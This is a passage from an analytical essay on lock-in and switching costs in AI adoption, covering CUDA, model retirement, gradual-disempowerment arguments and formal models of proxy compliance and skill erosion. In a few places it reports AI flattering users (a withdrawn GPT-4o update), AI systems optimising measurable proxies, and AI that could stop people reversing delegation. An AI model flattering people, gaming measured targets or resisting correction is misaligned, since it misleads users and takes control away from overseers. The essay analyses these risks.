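A company that makes serious use of a language model writes prompts, connects the model to its databases, works out which answers need checking and teaches its staff to do all this. The OECD expects large productivity gains to require such changes in core business processes, along with investment in data and skills. The investments that make AI most useful therefore also make it costly to switch to another system.

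Suppliers recognize this dependence. OpenAI lets workplaces whose workflows rely on an older model keep it for a limited period while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). GPT-4o also remained available to developers after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

When a supplier retires models often, its customers depend less on any one model, and they may also become less dependent on the supplier. Suppose a company has 300 prompts, and retesting each with a new model takes two hours. While its current model is still available, changing supplier means 900 extra hours of work: 600 to retest the prompts and 300 to rebuild the connections to its databases. When the supplier retires that model, the company has to retest the prompts anyway, so changing supplier adds only 300 hours. The household in the earlier example was in the same position when its boiler broke down.

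Colleagues who share prompts and procedures also have a small coordination problem, because an employee who changes tools alone may no longer be able to use the others' work. But a manager can tell everyone to change on the same day, a power that no individual LIBOR trader had over the rest of the market.

Agents could make it harder for a company to change suppliers, because the company gives them access to its email, files and internal software. The OECD warns that the resulting security concerns could raise switching costs and favour large suppliers that sell AI and security products together. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new forms of path dependence as agents take over the writing and testing of software. An agent's plans, stored notes and test results become the starting point for its next piece of work. The company can still switch if another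 supplier's agent can read this material, but otherwise it may have to recreate a record of decisions that no employee made or fully remembers.

### Nvidia's chips and CUDA

*Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reports that most advanced language models depend on powerful chips in data centres, a market that Nvidia dominates. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) attributes Nvidia's power to the performance of its chips and to CUDA, the company's software for programming them.

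CUDA benefits from an indirect network effect. Programmers write for it because many data centres have Nvidia chips, and data centres buy Nvidia chips partly because many programs already work on them. Developers also make complementary investments by writing kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular kind of chip. A company that switches to another kind of chip must rewrite or adapt its kernels.

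Large AI companies have nevertheless found other suppliers. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to buying enough chips from Nvidia's rival AMD to use 6 gigawatts of electricity. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

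Switching away from CUDA is easier for large companies. Suppose that adapting a company's software to another maker's chips costs $10 million, and that the new chips cut its computing costs by a fifth. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing saves $200 million a year and recovers the $10 million in under three weeks. A company that spends $5 million saves $1 million a year and needs ten years, by which time the chips will be obsolete. Thousands of smaller users can therefore stay locked in to CUDA even if the biggest customers leave.

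Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, sees concentration as a lasting feature of AI because progress has come from using more computing power and because chips, data centres and models complement one another. Companies that own several of these have an advantage over those that own one. The OECD partly shares this concern. It found vigorous competition among models but much less among the suppliers they depend on, and cites an estimate that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market in 2023. Its market-share figures are now three years old and predate some of the large orders for other companies' chips.

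### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

AI can now do some of the work of switching. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, to adapt software to AMD's MI355X chips. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the work took about three days instead of up to 12 months, and that Claude wrote almost all the kernels autonomously.

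The time saved is especially valuable because models are soon replaced. Suppose a company will use a model for 15 months, about as long as GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default, and AMD chips would save it $1 million a month. If adapting the software takes 12 months, the company saves $3 million over the remaining three. If it takes three days, the company saves nearly $15 million. If the work costs $5 million either way, the company would lose $2 million on the slow conversion and gain nearly $10 million on the fast one.

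The three-day figure is for one model and covers only prompt processing, the stage before the model starts generating an answer. The older figure of 12 months is an upper limit, so the usual saving may be smaller. But if any large customer can have its kernels rewritten in days, the years of work that programmers have put into CUDA, the most durable part of Nvidia's advantage, will do less to keep customers from leaving.

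Kernels are well suited to automatic conversion because engineers can easily check whether the new program produces the same numbers as the old one, and can time both. The same approach should work for much old business software and for converting data between formats, wherever a company can run the old and new systems on the same inputs and compare the outputs. It would have helped the #Keep4o protesters much less, because they could not have tested whether a new model had the manner they missed.

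AI cannot remove every obstacle to changing chips either. A company could use it to convert all its CUDA software quickly and still be unable to get enough Huawei chips to run it. Huawei, a Chinese company, makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output will provide roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls restrict its most important means of expanding.

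The conversion may also make a company dependent on an AI developer instead of its chipmaker. When the OECD wrote its brief, Anthropic was offering its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD thought such selective access could create implicit switching costs and give the chosen companies an unfair advantage. However, a company would keep the kernels it had already converted, and with eight developers competing at the frontier, it could probably find another to do the next conversion.

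### Contracts and rules

Contracts can keep a customer with a supplier even when no technical obstacle to switching remains. Because OpenAI and Meta have committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, they cannot simply spend that money elsewhere if a better chip appears. These contracts also reduce the two companies' dependence on Nvidia, so a customer may have to make a long commitment to one supplier to rely less on another.

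Rules can bind people who haven't signed anything, as American mortgage lenders found. But a rule that named a particular language model would be awkward because models change so often. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated, fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT's users knew, and that the most recent fixed copy is from November 2024. If a hospital's regulator had approved only the later version, the hospital would have had to seek a new approval when OpenAI withdrew it.

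Regulators could avoid this problem by approving any model that scores well enough on a specified test. Hospitals could then change models and suppliers freely, but they would all depend on the test. Developers would train their models to pass it, and insurers and software companies might write the passing score into their own contracts. If the test turned out to reward the wrong behaviour, as users' ratings did in April 2025, no single developer could correct it over a weekend. The regulator would have to change the rule and everyone who had relied on the score would have to adjust, which took eight years for credit scores in the mortgage market.

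## Whether reliance on AI could lock in a measured target

People might be slow to correct a shared test of AI models, but they would still know what it was for. Some researchers have a broader worry, that AI systems could pursue measurable goals throughout society and people could gradually lose the ability to change course.

### The drift argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

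Reported crime is another of Christiano's examples. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 600 of them. The police could halve the reported figure by preventing 500 crimes, or by making reporting so tedious that only 300 victims bother.

Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can try far more strategies than people can. He expects that for a while people will notice the bad results and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complex, he expects this correction to become too difficult for people as well, and they will hand it to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. In the first scenario of *What failure looks like*, people slowly lose any real influence over where their society is going.

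Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies mostly sell to people who earn money by working. Governments also depend on those workers' taxes. If AI did most of the work, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. This could happen even if nobody planned it and the AI systems did not seek power.

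Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stop the process just by noticing it. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money to influence lawmakers and public opinion.

### Which steps depend on lock-in

An AI system can be optimized for the wrong measure without any lock-in. One example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, which the company withdrew within days. The harm lasts only if something stops people from returning to what they used before.

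Competition can create a coordination problem that stops companies from checking an AI system's decisions. Suppose insurers earn 3 euros on each claim that an AI system handles, and having a person check the decision would cost 4 euros. An insurer that checked its claims alone would lose a euro on each one, or would have to raise its prices and lose customers. If all insurers had to check, they could all raise their prices, and many customers might think the checks were worth it.

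The loss of skills is another obstacle to going back. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning a task, and firms to stop training them for it, once they believe AI will take it over, even if AI can't yet do it well. Skills are complementary investments in the old way of working, and a firm that later wanted to return to it might find nobody qualified to hire.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI on a mass scale to hiring 100 billion employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could also prevent them from reversing the change. Only the first problem is lock-in. Making it easier to switch would not solve the second, because AI systems that could overpower their owners would stay in control anyway.

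### Protest and uneven adoption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by another author with considering the economy, politics and culture together, but objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people who are losing out also organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

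He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different laws and institutions. This is a strong objection to any prediction of a single worldwide outcome. A country that adopted AI more slowly would keep skills that others had lost, and the others could compare themselves with it. But it might not stay slow for long if it competed with them as the insurers do.

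A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink. Protest may therefore be most effective early on, when the harm is still small and easy to dismiss. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. His critique is a reason to think a gradual, unopposed loss of power is less likely, but it does not rule out lock-in.

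One of his examples, America's standard railway gauge, supports his emphasis on collective action better than he suggests. He attributes the standard largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War, but the South kept building 5-foot track for 20 years afterward, until most of its railways agreed to convert together.

### A supplier that does only what buyers can see

Both sides of this debate argue mostly from plausibility and historical analogy. Three papers from 2026 put parts of the argument into equations, which makes their assumptions easier to examine.

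In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider a supplier that sells an AI system to a customer such as a hospital. The supplier chooses how much to reduce the risk of harm and how much to let outsiders inspect, for example through documents and test results. The customer buys the system only if it can be inspected to a required standard, then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalize the supplier only if evidence of harm turns up.

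Monitoring gives the customer evidence it can use to obtain compensation or make a credible threat to leave. If leaving is expensive, the threat is weak and the customer monitors less. The customer then finds less evidence, so the supplier expects smaller penalties and does less to reduce harm. The supplier still meets the inspection standard, but it is no more open than the standard requires, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. The standard is a measured target that the supplier can meet without making the system safe.

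In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the supplier does nothing. The letter *e* is how much the supplier reduces that chance, *m* is the customer's monitoring, *s* is the switching cost, and Δ is the strength of independent audits. The required inspection level is 0.2, and exp(*x*) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power *x*.

| Quantity | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.6 − *e* | The original risk minus what the supplier removes. |
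| Chance of evidence | 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) | Inspection and monitoring both make evidence more likely. |
| Monitoring, *m* | (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) ÷ (1 + *s*) | The customer monitors more when more harm remains, and less when switching is expensive. |
| Harm reduction, *e* | 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) ÷ (1 + *m*) + Δ, up to 0.6 | The supplier reduces harm until going further would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. |

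Even without audits, the last equation gives a number slightly larger than the chance of evidence. A supplier that reduces harm also gives the customer less reason to monitor, which lowers the supplier's expected penalties a little more.

| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Harm reduction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
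| Free switching | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Easier switching with audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in with audits | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson give the results for high lock-in, easier switching, and easier switching with audits. The other two rows follow from the same equations. They show that lock-in makes the problem worse but does not create it, because expected harm would be 0.21 even if switching were free. Strong enough audits remove all the harm at any switching cost, and in this example a strength of about 0.42 is enough.

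That conclusion depends on audits being independent and leading to penalties. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become a formality, since the auditor and the supplier both have an interest in looking rigorous. Their model also has only one supplier that chooses once, so it leaves out rivals that might compete on safety. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real product.

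If the model is right, then as customers build more of their work around one supplier's system, the supplier's documents should stay just as good while monitoring declines and harm increases. Researchers could test this by comparing incident rates with how much of each customer's software works only with that supplier. But customers with riskier work might also be the most dependent, so a better test would use a rule that made switching easier for some customers but not for others.

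### Lost skill as a switching cost

A customer can also become dependent on AI by forgetting how to work without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person does a task either alone or with AI. The value of working alone equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while the value of working with AI is *b* for everyone. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy anyone who is doing better.

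If everyone starts as an expert, working alone is worth 1, so AI spreads only when *b* is above 1. But once everyone relies on AI, they do not go back to working alone when *b* falls just below 1. Anyone who stops using AI has almost no skill at first, so nobody has much reason to copy them, and they will probably return to AI before they have relearned the task. In Lambiotte's main example, the population returns to working alone only if *b* falls below about 0.32.

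Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on history. If *b* is 0.6, a population of experts keeps working alone and earns 1 each, while a population that relies on AI keeps using it and earns 0.6 each. The lost skill is an unusual switching cost because people incur it only when they leave AI, and it grows the longer they have used it.

Whether people can return to working mostly without AI depends on how fast they relearn. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not change either threshold, but it affects how quickly a temporary advantage can lock people in. Lambiotte simulated a period of cheap AI by temporarily raising *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 in a population where people occasionally tried the other way of working at random. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the period lasted 15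 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

The people in this model copy what works now and do not plan ahead. At the model's speed of relearning, someone who gave up AI when *b* was 0.6 would earn less than AI users for under five weeks and would have made up the loss after about 11 weeks. A patient person would therefore gain by giving up AI even if no one else did, so this is not strictly lock-in.

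But in the model, lost skills return quickly, with about 63 percent of a skill coming back in five weeks. If that took five years, as it might for a surgeon, making up the loss would take about 11 years. Few employers would pay for such long retraining, since the employee could then leave for another firm, as typists could in the 1880s.

The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. In one set of simulations, every population started with 70 percent of people using AI and the same average skill, but some ended up entirely reliant on AI and others gave it up completely. Skill held by people who worked without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as skill held by AI users. An organization that wants to be able to stop using AI may therefore do better to keep some staff working without it than to rely on what its AI users remember.

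Lambiotte cites studies of people losing skills, including experienced doctors who had routinely used AI assistance in endoscopies (internal examinations with a camera). These studies support the model's assumption that people forget, but they do not show that an organization would be unable to recover.

To test that, researchers would have to follow organizations as they reduced or reversed their use of AI, and measure how well staff worked without it before, during and after the change. If Lambiotte is right, recovery should depend more on how quickly people relearn, and on the skill of those who still work without AI, than on how many people had been using it. He has not calibrated the model against any data, so its thresholds are not forecasts.

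### When people stop checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model, in which a technology gains value with each new user. Hila adds the quality of the work, which can fall as more people delegate to AI without checking the results. The value of delegating to each person is

quality ÷ effort + *r* × number of people delegating,

where *r* is the gain from each other person who works the same way. Quality may improve at first. Later it falls, as undetected errors spread and people become worse at recognizing them.

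Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows how this could trap people. Suppose 100 people use AI and *r* is 0.03. Those who check its work carefully spend 4 units of effort and achieve a quality of 20, which is worth 5. Delegating without checking takes only 2 units of effort, but quality falls from 20 by 0.12 for each person who does it.

If everyone checks, each person gets 5 + 3 = 8. The first to stop checking gets 10, so others stop too. Once everyone has stopped, quality is down to 8 and each person gets 4 + 3 = 7. They would all be better off if they all checked, but anyone who started checking again alone would get only 5. Hila calls such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. As with the students on TikTok, somebody would have to enforce an agreement to change.

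The trap fails if quality falls fast enough. With a loss of 0.18 per person, quality would be 2 if everyone delegated, and each person would get 4. A person would then do better by checking alone, so the group would settle with about two-thirds of its members delegating. Hila similarly expects this kind of lock-in to become unstable if undetected errors multiply.

However, people will start checking again only if they notice that quality has fallen. If wrong answers are fluent enough to look like work of quality 20, delegating seems to be worth 13, and nobody sees a reason to stop.

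Hila's formula is the least developed of the three models, and its main assumption could be wrong. If AI systems improve faster than people's checking gets worse, quality could rise even as everyone delegates. Researchers could test the assumption by comparing groups that use the same AI model, to see whether errors in their shared work increase with the proportion of people who don't check. Hila also expects some people to keep checking because they value accuracy, and thinks institutions could encourage more checking through disclosure rules and audits.

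### When someone will pay to switch

There are reasons to expect people to correct a bad target, and none of these models is evidence that society is already locked in to one. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would then largely reverse problems such as Facebook's maximization of clicks. He thought partial loss of control was unstable, so people would either recover control or lose nearly all of it. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

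An economic version of this reply is close to Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about the owner of a better technology. If a bad target does visible and serious harm, somebody can profit by helping people to abandon it. Suppose 200 cities use an AI system to decide benefit claims, and its target is the number of cases it closes. It wrongly rejects many people, at a total cost of 50 million euros a year. A better system that cost 60 million to introduce would pay for itself in less than 15 months. A supplier could offer to introduce it for a share of the savings, and AI might make the work cheaper, as it did when Anthropic adapted its software to AMD's chips.

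This argument is good where the customer can see the harm and bears it. It can fail when nobody measures the harm. A claimant who gives up after a wrong rejection counts as a closed case, so the mistake improves the system's score. A supplier will struggle to sell a remedy for a loss that does not appear in the cities' records.

The argument can also fail because no single party would collect enough of the gains to pay for the change. Suppose claimants bear 48 million euros of the annual cost and the cities only 2 million. At 5 percent interest, saving 2 million a year is worth 40 million to the cities, so they will not spend 60 million on new software. Divided ownership similarly kept British railways from replacing coal wagons. The claimants would gain far more than the cities, but thousands of people on low incomes cannot easily pool their money to buy the software.

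The same obstacle can prevent people from making good use of AI. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI software to write up their consultations. The software saves each doctor time, but the larger gains come only if enough doctors reorganize their appointments around it. Suppose reorganizing costs each doctor 10 units and would produce 40 units of benefit per doctor if they all did it. If doctors keep a fifth of that benefit, they get 8 units and have no reason to reorganize. If they keep half, they get 20, but reorganizing is still worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too. Ercole therefore expects hospitals to stop at partial adoption, particularly if doctors do not trust the hospitals to share the gains.

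Finally, a correction can fail because no alternative is ready to use. Suppose a newspaper exposes the wrong rejections and the cities decide to stop using the system at once. If the staff who used to decide claims have left, the cities may have to keep using it for years while they train replacements. Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, similarly distinguishes seeing errors from being able to correct them. In his basic formula, a society's ability to put a technology right is the openness of the systems it runs on multiplied by its capacity to correct mistakes. Scores of 0.9 for openness and 0.1 for correction give 0.09, less than the 0.16 from scoring 0.4 on both. Multiplying the two is an assumption, but it fits the example, since being free to choose another system does little good if nobody can run it.

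The cities could reduce two of these problems by having staff decide a random 2 percent of claims without AI. They could then estimate how often the system was wrong, and some staff would stay in practice. But these reviews would be easy to cut to save money in a year when nothing seemed to be going wrong.

A law requiring cities to compensate everyone they wrongly rejected could change who bears the cost, which deciding some claims by hand would not do. If the cities had to pay the full 50 million euros a year, replacing the system would be worth 1 billion euros to them instead of 40 million. Burnat and Davidson's model includes a similar remedy, a penalty tied directly to harm, which works even when the customer hardly monitors the system. In practice, somebody would still have to find the people who had been wrongly rejected, and a 2 percent sample would identify only a few of them.
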